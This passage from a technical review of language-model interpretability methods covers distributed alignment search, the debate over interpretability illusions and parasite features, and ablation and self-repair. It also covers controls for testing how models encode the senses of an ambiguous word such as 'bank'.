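| By size of contribution | 49.6% | +0.000005 |
| Random | 50.6% | −0.000008 |
| By vector length | 48.4% | −0.000037 |

The 100% result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers used the human answers to pick the best of 32 vectors. If each vector had an independent 50% chance of raising the score, all 32 would fail only about once in 4 billion cases. The 89.8% result is more informative because the vector was chosen without the human answers. Overlap probably still raises this figure, since the prompt asks for a substitute and the model's top predictions likely include some that people suggested. The same procedure succeeded in 81.3% of cases with Pythia-410M and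 85.4% with OPT-350M.

Even with the best vector, the substitutes' combined probability rises by only about 0.16% of its value, for example from 5% to 5.008%. The shift is this small partly because the gate ended training at about −0.05, so with a boost of 1.2, the edit subtracts only about 1% of the weighted sense vector. Cruz and Aji kept the boost small to leave the rest of the prediction almost unchanged.

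They also compared the sense vectors with a simpler edit that changes one number in the original model's state, again chosen using the human substitutes. The simpler edit raised the score 6.2 times as much as the sense vectors did, but the KL divergence between the edited and original predictions was 31 times as large. They conclude that the sense vectors steer more precisely. However, for small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, and 6.2 squared is about 38. If the simpler edit were scaled down to the same gain, it would disturb the prediction about as little as the sense vectors do, or slightly less.

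## Finding the subspace that carries a category

A difference of means points from one sense to the other, but the experimenter computes it without using the model's predictions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses those predictions to choose the direction, or a subspace of several directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed it to test whether a network follows a stated algorithm. The experimenter swaps part of a state between two sentences, compares the model's output with the one the algorithm predicts, and adjusts which part to swap until the two agree.

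### Rotate, swap and rotate back

A rotation R describes the same state in new coordinates. DAS rotates the base and source states, copies the first k coordinates from source to base, and rotates back:

h′ = R⁻¹[P R h(source) + (I − P) R h(base)]

Here P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I − P does the opposite. If k is 1 and u is the unit vector for that coordinate, this simplifies to

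h′ = h(base) + [u · h(source) − u · h(base)] u

This operation sets a coordinate to its value in one source sentence. If k covers all coordinates, DAS becomes an ordinary patch.

In the earlier two-number example, u was (0.6, 0.8). Let the base be the savings state (2, 1) and the source the river state (3, 5). In the rotated coordinates they are (2, −1) and (5.8, 0.6). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (5.8, −1), and rotating back gives (4.28, 4.04).

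Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 and 1. Its two neurons are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For the input (0, 1) the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying h₁ from the second run into the first should have the effect of changing x₁ to 1, which would make the output "true", but the sum is only 1.54 and the output stays "false". The copy fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. A rotation by 20 degrees separates the inputs, and copying the coordinate for x₁ then gives the right output.

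### Training and scoring the rotation

The experimenter has to write down a causal model first. For "bank", it could be that the cue sets the sense, and the sense decides whether "flooded" or "robbed" is more likely. If a swap replaces the sense in the base with that of the source, this model predicts the word that fits the source's sense. Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(y* | base, source, R)

where y* is the causal model's answer and the sum runs over pairs of sentences. Gradient descent changes only R, and the language model's weights stay fixed. It is practical to compare just "flooded" and "robbed", so that p(flooded) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), where S is the usual score. A river source that moves S to 0.5 then has a loss of 0.47, and one that moves it to 3 has a loss of 0.05.

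Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the causal model's answer. Suppose there are four sentences, two for each sense, and the network prefers the right word in all of them. They form 16 base-source pairs, counting each sentence paired with itself. The results for the trained swap are invented.

| Base and source | Combinations | Correct if nothing changes | Correct after a trained swap |
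|---|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Different senses | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 16 | 8 (IIA 0.5) | 14 (IIA 0.875) |

An intervention that does nothing scores 0.5, so accuracy on pairs with different senses is worth reporting separately. IIA also doesn't measure shifts that leave the same word ahead, so a swap that moves the score from −2 to −0.1 counts as a failure.

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither, written (w = x) = (y = z). For an algorithm that computes w = x and y = z before comparing the results, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while alignments with individual neurons reached at most 0.73. For an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed at about 0.5, which is chance. All these accuracies were measured on the training data.

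They also fine-tuned BERT on sentence pairs that differ in one word, and found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails the other (IIA 1.00). A second rotation, trained inside that subspace, showed that it encoded the identities of the words, from which later layers could compute the relation. Similarly, a subspace that swaps the sense of "bank" perfectly could encode only the word "river" or "savings", not the sense. Training a second rotation inside that subspace could test for this.

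The experimenter also has to choose k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) automates the choice by learning, for each rotated coordinate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that coordinate to swap.

### Swaps that open an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that a swap can change the output as intended without changing the information that the model normally uses. This can happen when the swapped direction combines a disconnected direction, along which base and source differ but which later layers ignore, with a dormant one. The state hardly varies between inputs along a dormant direction, but moving it along that direction would change the output. A swap along the direction halfway between the two uses the difference along the disconnected direction to move the state along the dormant one.

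Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input. For an input x, the hidden units (h₁, h₂, h₃) have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. So h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant because it is always 0, and h₃ carries the signal. A base input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5).

| Swapped direction | New state | Output |
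|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal parts of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap sets h₂ to 2, which produces the source's output even though h₃ keeps its base value. On every ordinary input, h₂ is 0.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, where the task was to complete a sentence with the name that had appeared only once. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names. Swapping the order should make the model choose the wrong name. At the last token, they compared the neurons of the layer 8 MLP with the whole state after that layer. The MLP turns 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on anything later. Every direction in the state can affect some later component, so there they removed the part of the direction that has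 no effect on three Name Mover heads.

| What they swapped | MLP: advantage lost | MLP: answers flipped | State: advantage lost | State: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

"Advantage lost" is the average drop in the right name's logit lead, as a share of the original lead. When it exceeds 100%, the wrong name usually has the higher logit. In the MLP, swapping one direction removed almost half of the lead, although swapping all the neurons slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the swap left out its ignored part. In the state, all three swaps had similar effects. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so the MLP direction was not simply overfitted to its training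 examples.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such swaps exist but reject the word "illusion". Later layers will usually ignore some of the variation that inputs produce in a model's states. In the three-unit network, for example, every state is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so the states themselves vary along a direction that includes the disconnected unit. A direction is therefore not necessarily wrong just because later layers ignore part of it.

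They apply the removal test to h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Only the part of h₃ along the output weights (0, 2, 1) can affect the output, and that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5, so h₃ seems to fail the test.

However, this result depends on the vector's length. The same calculation leaves the mixed direction with 40% of its effect, more than h₃ keeps. If we rescale both shortened vectors to length 1, as a swap along a direction requires, each gives an output of 5 and passes. The network has only one output, so the test reduces both directions to the same vector and cannot distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden units can put the mixed direction in the place of h₃.

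The evidence from GPT-2 is more useful. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got almost the same accuracy, 70% for the state and 4% for the MLP. They read the 4% as a failure to find anything, but Makelov and colleagues had already argued that answers depend on several components, and that three with an effect like this one would flip them. Wu and colleagues also object that the measure can exaggerate an effect. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, it loses half of its advantage but the model behaves as before. The objection is fair when the two names are nearly tied, but in this task the right name was on average about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, so losing almost half of its logit lead is a large change.

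Both groups therefore find a strong direction in the state and a weak one in the MLP. They disagree mainly about what a successful swap means. A successful swap shows that later layers can respond to a change along that direction, which Wu and colleagues regard as a real fact about the network. IIA alone doesn't show whether the model relies on the direction in ordinary sentences.

Wu and colleagues also criticize Makelov and colleagues for training directions on single pairs of facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such a direction can overfit, and it tests only a trivial causal model that returns the source's answer. An experiment on "bank" has the same weakness if the base and source share a frame, because the expected word is then the one the model already predicts for the source. A base with a different ending, such as "The savings bank is full of", avoids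 this.

### Parasite features

Makelov and colleagues consider the state less prone to the problem than an MLP. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, produced a similar effect there by using a slightly more flexible map. With a rotation, a swap of one coordinate has to measure the difference between the states along the same direction in which it changes them. An invertible linear map can measure along one vector, r, and make the change along another, w:

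h′ = h(base) + [r · (h(source) − h(base))] w, with r · w = 1

Suppose the first number in a state is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model uses a plural verb if the second number is positive. Both words are singular, with states (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Swapping from "woman" into "man" along a single direction can raise the second number to 0 at most, so the verb stays singular. If the swap instead reads with r = (1, 0.5) and writes along w = (0, 2), it raises the second number to 3, and the verb becomes plural.

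Sutter and colleagues trained such a map on Pythia-1B to make the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, yet the swaps worked well on held-out sentences. A rotation had a weaker and less consistent effect. They call such a link a parasite feature, and prove that one exists whenever some direction separates two groups of inputs clearly enough and another direction steers the output. They also prove a version of this result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

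The gender rule is obviously absurd, but a parasite feature can also look plausible. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the model evidently doesn't need this subspace to add.

Another check is to map the subspace, which Sutter and colleagues did by moving states to points all over it and recording the outputs. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the states from singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce their verb forms. For the parasite features, the states lay in a region where the output doesn't change, and only the swap pushed them out of it. This push is one form of the harmful departure from natural states that Grant and colleagues describe, though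 the model may still reach the edited state on other inputs.

### Flexible maps fit almost any algorithm

Models may also store some information in ways that no linear map can isolate, and a non-linear map is the obvious remedy. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, any network can be aligned with any algorithm for its task. The proof rests on five assumptions:

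- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state can produce each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, since each input produces a unique state, a flexible enough map can identify the base and source inputs and pick a state that produces the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

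In practice, non-linear maps can reach a high IIA even when the network can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Rotations came close to this only once the model was fully trained.

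These maps worked on new prompts but failed when the names in the test prompts were absent from the training prompts. The theorem doesn't rule out such failures, because it only establishes that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting.

Philosophers have noted a similar problem, that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts as an implementation, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that such questions are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. On that view, a mapping trained on "bank" gains support if it also predicts the effects of swapping states in new sentences.

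Generalization narrows the choice of maps but may still leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that many algorithms can align with the same network. Sutter and colleagues found that maps restricted to rotations sometimes reached a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task.

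### Rebuilding a patch from learned parts

A more demanding approach is to state how the parts of a state fit together and then try to build a patch from them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe a state as a sum of pairs, each consisting of a filler (such as "actor") and a role (such as subject):

h ≈ W vec(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler vector f by every number in the role vector r and arranging the products in one long vector. W and b convert this vector into a state. Zhang and McCoy learned f, r, W and b from states that the model produced on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef".

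For patching, they used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which "linguist" should complete. In the other prompt, the first subject is "actor". Instead of running the model on both prompts, Zhang and McCoy took the real state from one and computed the other state by exchanging the filler in the subject role:

h(actor) ≈ h(linguist) − W vec[(f(linguist) − f(actor)) ⊗ r(subject)]

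They compared the two methods at every layer and at 14 token positions in OLMo-2-13B. The two methods' restoration scores, which correspond to recovery, had a correlation of 0.9998 and differed by 0.00098 on average. The correlations in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were above 0.9999.

So the learned difference between two occupations is enough to reproduce the effect of a patch. But the test is easier to pass than these figures suggest, because most of the rebuilt state comes from a real one. Positions where patching has little effect in either version probably raise the agreement further.

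The result also gives only limited support to the idea of fillers and roles. Because only the subject changes, the formula in effect subtracts a vector for "linguist" and adds one for "actor", which a difference of means could also do. A stricter test would be to learn the vector for "linguist" only from sentences where it is the object, then use it to patch the subject. The main patching comparison doesn't test whether the learned parts generalize to combinations of filler and role that were missing from training, though they did in a separate exploratory experiment.

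### Checking a sense subspace

A single direction in GPT-2 Small has 767 free parameters, and a study of one word may have fewer sentence pairs than that. High IIA on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence that the direction carries the category. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when the training data contain only a few names, so testing on held-out cues, frames and words is essential. Even success on new cues doesn't establish whether the subspace holds the word's sense or the cue's identity, as the BERT result shows.

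The experimenter should also repeat the whole search, including training the rotation, on a network with random weights. If IIA is about as high there, the search itself probably explains the result. Geiger and colleagues could not raise IIA above chance in small random networks, but it rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP in GPT-2 random weights and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP.

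It makes sense to start with a rotation and a single direction, and to allow more dimensions or a more flexible map only if that fails. Reporting IIA at each step shows how much the added flexibility contributes. If only a flexible map works, the model may still store the sense non-linearly, but showing this requires other evidence, such as the effect of removing the subspace from natural states.

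Finally, the subspace swap needs to be compared with a patch of the whole state at the same position and layer, on the same sentence pairs. If patching the whole state of "bank" gives a recovery of 0.05 and swapping one direction gives 0.6, the swap may have activated a normally unused pathway. It may also have changed only one of two parts of the state whose effects normally cancel, though Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely. A small excess over the whole-state patch is less suspicious, because that patch also copies differences that can work against the intended change. In the name task, swapping the direction in the state removed 140.7% of the right name's lead and patching the whole state removed 123.6%, and that direction passed the removal test.

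## Removing neurons and attention heads

Patching the state at "bank" can show that later predictions depend on it, but it doesn't show which neurons and attention heads put the word's sense there or use it afterwards. To find them, experimenters use ablation. They replace the output of a neuron or head with a value that carries no information about the sentence, then measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

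### Zero, average or resample

The simplest ablation replaces a component's output with zero. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of reference sentences, and resample ablation uses its output on another sentence, picked at random. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

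*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the reference sentences and keep information that is constant. If every reference sentence contains "bank", averaging a neuron's activation over them keeps its information about the word itself but removes information that distinguishes the word's senses. Averaging over general text removes both.

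In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all these replacements on one scale. They pair each sentence with a partner of the opposite category, here the other sense. Let a be the neuron's activation in the sentence, m the midpoint between the activations in the two sentences, and v the replacement value. The dose is

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 at "bank" in a river sentence and 0.4 in a savings sentence (invented numbers). In the river sentence, a dose of 1 leaves the activation at 2.0. A dose of 0 removes the difference between the senses by setting the activation to the midpoint, 1.2, and a dose of −1 sets it to 0.4, its value in the savings sentence.

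| Replacement | Value | Dose in the river sentence | Dose in the savings sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average, senses equally common | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, senses as in CoarseWSD-20 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.92 |
| Resample from a river sentence | 2.0 | 1 | −1 |
| Resample from a savings sentence | 0.4 | −1 | 1 |

Zero is below both natural values, so it pushes the river sentence past the savings value and strengthens the financial signal in the savings sentence. The average over CoarseWSD-20 has almost the same effect as a patch from a savings sentence, because the river sense is rare in that dataset. Only the balanced average removes the sense from both sentences.

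### Damage that has nothing to do with the sense

Setting activations to zero can also break a model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examines a few entries in the state that are far larger than the rest and vary little relative to their average. Setting them to zero raised perplexity (prediction error) to infinity in one model and to between 4,759 and 5,729 in another, depending on the text. Setting them to their average changed almost nothing. The models depend on these entries being large, but a nearly constant number can't carry much information about the sense of a word.

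*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do damage. It deletes information about the input, and it may also insert misleading information, which the paper calls "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, the paper uses gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage. This constant carries no information about the input either, so any additional damage from zero, the average or a resampled value must come from spoofing. On the task where GPT-2 Small has to pick the name that has appeared only once, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as resampling, so most of the damage from those three methods was spoofing.

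Setting a component's output to zero can also hide its contribution. A transformer rescales its final state before converting it into logits. Removing one head's output often makes that state smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything else in it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found this effect in a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Setting the head's output to zero could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been increasing that logit.

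A simpler mistake is to zero a head's output at the wrong step. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector, which a final matrix then mixes. To remove one head, the experimenter has to zero its part of the vector before applying this matrix. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed the same positions after the matrix, and compared the two versions on a task where GPT-2 Small had to repeat a sequence of four words. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

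Huang then tested the top five heads from the correct version on new examples. Ablating them one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because GPT-2 was right 99.5% of the time, and ablating a head could lower the model's confidence considerably without changing any answer.

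### When other components compensate

Removing a component may have little effect even when the model normally uses it, because later components may make up for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the logit of the model's top-ranked token, and late MLPs that normally lower this logit lowered it less. For the middle layers, these changes together restored most of the lost logit.

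Rushing and Nanda found the same for single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They compared how much ablating a head changed the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. For the same head, the amount of compensation varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

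The best-known example comes from the name task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the task's three main Name Mover heads changes the correct name's logit lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so ablating one head at a time would underestimate the importance of both groups.

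To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured each remaining head's effect with and without the main heads, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew without them. The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, which damaged the model about as much, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

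Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on when needed. They argue that the compensating components already act as counterweights to the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation leaves them with less to oppose. To test this, they varied the strength of the intervention. A dormant backup should not respond until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the intervention's strength. In four chat models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 directions responded in proportion, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths predicted those at two intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. On the name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect also responded in proportion.

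Both processes may occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one after another from Pythia-410M. The activity of the heads that normally suppress copying fell almost to zero, while the backup response grew. In either case, an experimenter who finds no effect from removing one head should remove it together with others before calling it irrelevant.

### Word form and word meaning

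A neuron that responds to "bank" in both senses may represent both meanings, or it may respond only to the word's form. Researchers often call such neurons polysemantic and argue that models compress several concepts into one neuron because they have more concepts to represent than neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa suspected that many of these neurons only detect the word's form. To test this, they compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design, shown here with "savings bank" as the first member of each pair.

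| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | S: "merchant bank" | P: "river bank" |
| Different word | Y: "lender" | U: "guitar" |

The letters stand for the average similarity between the MLP neurons' activations at the two words. Ait Hou and Hwa measured it for 407 words from SemCor in nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. Only 251 of the words had usable synonyms. In every model, P was higher than Y, so sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. Their lexical contribution ratio expresses the difference as a share of the whole range:

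R = (P − Y) / (S − U)

If word form adds f to the similarity, meaning adds m, and the two don't interact, then R = (f − m) / (f + m). R is 0 when both contribute equally and 1 when only form contributes. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form's share of the total, (1 + R) / 2, fell from about 87% to about 65%.

Much of this comes from the embeddings, which are the same for every occurrence of a word. Alone, they give a ratio of 0.71 in GPT-2. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that the first layer exceeds this baseline in all the left-to-right models they compared, and they conclude that the network amplifies word form. But the increase in GPT-2 is tiny, and its later layers are all well below the baseline. The model seems instead to start with the word's form and gradually add information about its meaning.

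### Neurons that prefer one sense

Ait Hou and Hwa then classified individual neurons with a sense-selectivity index:

index = |μ(A) − μ(B)| / σ

Here μ(A) and μ(B) are the neuron's average activations for the word's two senses, and σ is their pooled standard deviation. They call neurons with an index above 2 sense-selective, and neurons with an index below 0.5 and above-median activation sense-blind. In the smaller models, less than 1% of neurons were sense-selective.

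Some of these neurons may have passed by chance, since the words had only 5 to 15 sentences per sense. If activations followed a bell curve, about 1.3% of neurons with no real preference would exceed the threshold of 2 for a word with five sentences per sense, and about 0.03% would for a word with ten. Choosing neurons on one set of sentences and ablating them on another is therefore safer.

The researchers ablated groups of neurons by replacing their activations at the target word with their dataset averages, in all layers at once. The selective, blind and random groups had the same number of neurons per layer. Measured by KL divergence, ablating selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating blind or random ones in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion. Before ablation, GPT-2 favoured words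 that fit the right sense with 73% accuracy. Ablating selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for blind neurons.

The table gives the change in GPT-2's perplexity for 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group. Positive numbers mean worse predictions, and specificity is the absolute difference between the two changes.

| Ablated neurons | Sense-A sentences | Sense-B sentences | Specificity |
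|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |

The result for sense B is convincing. Ablating its neurons raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and hardly affected other sentences. The evidence for sense A is much weaker. Ablating its neurons raised perplexity by 0.55, but removing random neurons lowered it by 0.64 on the same sentences, which is a larger change.

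The interpretation of the +0.55 depends on why removing the random group changed perplexity by −0.64. If removing almost any neurons at this position tends to lower perplexity, the random group is the right baseline, and removing the sense-A neurons raised perplexity by 1.19 points relative to it. But if the −0.64 is due to chance in a single draw, the +0.55 could be due to chance as well. Ait Hou and Hwa give no margins of error for these figures. Drawing many random groups, as Huang did with 1,000 sets of control heads, would settle the question.

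They also describe selective ablation as 6.6 times as specific as blind ablation, which matches the average of the two senses. For sense A alone, it is less than 3 times as specific as ablating blind neurons and about twice as specific as ablating random ones. The measure also ignores the direction of change, so the random group scores 0.32 even though predictions improved for both senses.

The experiment supports the claim that some neurons contribute more to predictions for one sense than for the other. It is weaker evidence that those neurons store the sense, because they could be passing on the topic or the cue, and the same information may be present elsewhere. On CoarseWSD-20, a classifier using only sense-blind neurons in GPT-2 still reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for selective neurons. The dataset's unbalanced senses probably inflate both figures, but neurons that appear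 sense-blind individually may still carry the sense jointly.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18–36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses, and an autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. But such a feature does not necessarily encode word form. The main example did not distinguish between the senses of 232 words, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, far too many to identify any one word.

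Ait Hou and Hwa also applied the distinction to knowledge editing. They used ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues that rewrites MLP weights, to change the predictions for one sense while leaving the other alone. Limiting the edits to selective neurons raised a selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.002).

### Heads that attend to the cue

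An attention head has to bring information from the cue to "bank" before a neuron there can respond to the word's sense. Rivière and Trott looked for such heads in the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. They measured disambiguation on 504 RAW-C pairs using R², the share of variance in human relatedness ratings explained by the distances between states.

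In the 14-million-parameter model, R² rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000 and was close to its final value by step 2,000. At about the same time, two heads in layer 3 began to attend from the noun to its cue. By the end of training, one of them gave the cue 76% of its attention on average. Changes in the attention of some heads accounted for up to 77% of the variation in R² over training.

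However, a model learns many things in the same period. Across repeated training runs, the 14M model also began to prefer "wooden beam" to "beam wooden" at around these steps. Matching timing is therefore useful for finding candidate heads, but it is weak evidence that they cause the improvement.

The cue came directly before the noun, so a head that attended to the cue might only have been attending to the previous word. To check this, Rivière and Trott compared each head's attention to the cue with its attention to preceding words in general. At the end of training, only one of the two heads in the 14M model still showed a significant preference for cues. That head had switched its attention to "of" in "friendly sort of lamb", so neither head passed both tests. In the 410M model, several heads kept attending to the cue after every change to it. The researchers chose the six heads from this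 model that scored best across all these tests for ablation.

They ablated the heads by setting their query and key matrices to zero. An ablated head still adds something to the state, but the words at other positions no longer determine where it attends. In a second version, they reset the matrices to their values from the first training step. As controls, they ablated other heads from the same layers.

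In the 14M model, zeroing the candidate heads lowered R² by 0.03 more than zeroing the controls, averaged over training, and the second version lowered it by 0.05 more. These are substantial losses for a model whose R² only reaches 0.15. In the 410M model, the extra loss was about 0.001 averaged over layers, and there was none in the layer with the best R². The loss was mainly in the first 12 layers and had disappeared by the last ones. Rivière and Trott suggest that this is because the functions of the model's 384 heads overlap. One could test that explanation by searching for heads whose effect grows once the candidates are zeroed, as Gong and colleagues do.

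These results show that the heads in the small model help separate the states of an ambiguous noun, but not that they store its senses. A head that moves information from "marinated" to "lamb" may do the same for "pork", a possibility Rivière and Trott did not test. The results also don't show whether the heads affect the model's prediction of the next word, because R² measures only how the states are arranged.

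Such heads can also be in different layers in different training runs of the same model. In nine runs of the 14M model that differed only in their random seed, attention to the cue developed at similar steps, but the head that attended most strongly to it was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Researchers therefore have to search for these heads again in each trained model.

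## Checking that the effect is specific

An edit at the token "bank" can raise the score of "flooded" over "robbed" without changing the word's sense. The edit may damage the model or change many other things in the prediction at once. To rule out these explanations, the experimenter repeats the measurement with control edits, which should have much less effect if the change in sense caused the original result.

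### Five controls

| Control | False reading it rules out |
|---|---|
| Swap between two sentences with the same sense | The effect shows a change of sense, when any new cue would produce it |
| State from an unrelated word | The edit adds the new sense, when it only erases the old one |
| Random direction of equal length | The direction matters, when any push of that size would do |
| Direction from shuffled sense labels | The labels matter, when any direction built from these states would do |
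| Category that should not change | The edit affects only the sense, when it also affects other properties |

For the first control, the experimenter copies the state of "bank" from "The merchant bank was" into "The savings bank was". This swap should barely change the score.

A state from "The steel guitar was" removes the financial sense without adding anything about rivers. That alone probably makes "robbed" less likely, which raises the score. A river state should raise the score further and also make "flooded" more likely.

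A random direction is a weak control. In a state with 768 numbers, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction (the typical cosine is about 0.04), so adding it may mostly change the state in ways that later layers don't respond to. Shuffling the labels gives a harder test. The experimenter reassigns "river" and "financial" at random among the training sentences, recomputes the difference of means and rescales it to the length of the real direction. The result lies among the directions along which the states of "bank" actually vary. One shuffle can resemble the true labels by chance, so the experimenter needs many. If training produced the direction, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), the experimenter has to repeat the training for each shuffle.

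Grammatical number is a good choice for the last control because it has no logical connection to the word's sense. If the edit swaps a subspace, the source must also differ from the base in number, since otherwise the swap could not reveal an effect on number. For example, if the source is "The river banks nearby" and the base is "The savings bank nearby", "was" should remain much more probable than "were" after the edit.

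### A large effect that fails a control

The invented numbers below are average changes in score over 100 savings sentences, which start at −2. The river sentences have a score of 3.

| Edit at "bank" | Log p(flooded) | Log p(robbed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| River state | +1.5 | −1.0 | +2.5 |
| Same-sense state | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| "Guitar" state | −0.4 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| Sense direction | −0.8 | −3.6 | +2.8 |
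| Random direction | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Shuffled-label directions | −1.0 | −3.4 | +2.4 |

The sense direction has the largest effect, with a recovery of 0.56, and raises the score 14 times as much as the random direction. But the shuffled directions achieve 2.4 of the 2.8 points, so the sense labels contribute very little. The log-probability of "flooded" fell, and the score rose only because that of "robbed" fell further. This suggests that, at this strength, a push along almost any direction in which the states vary damages the prediction. The experimenter could try a weaker push and see whether the sense direction then has a clearly larger effect than the shuffled ones.

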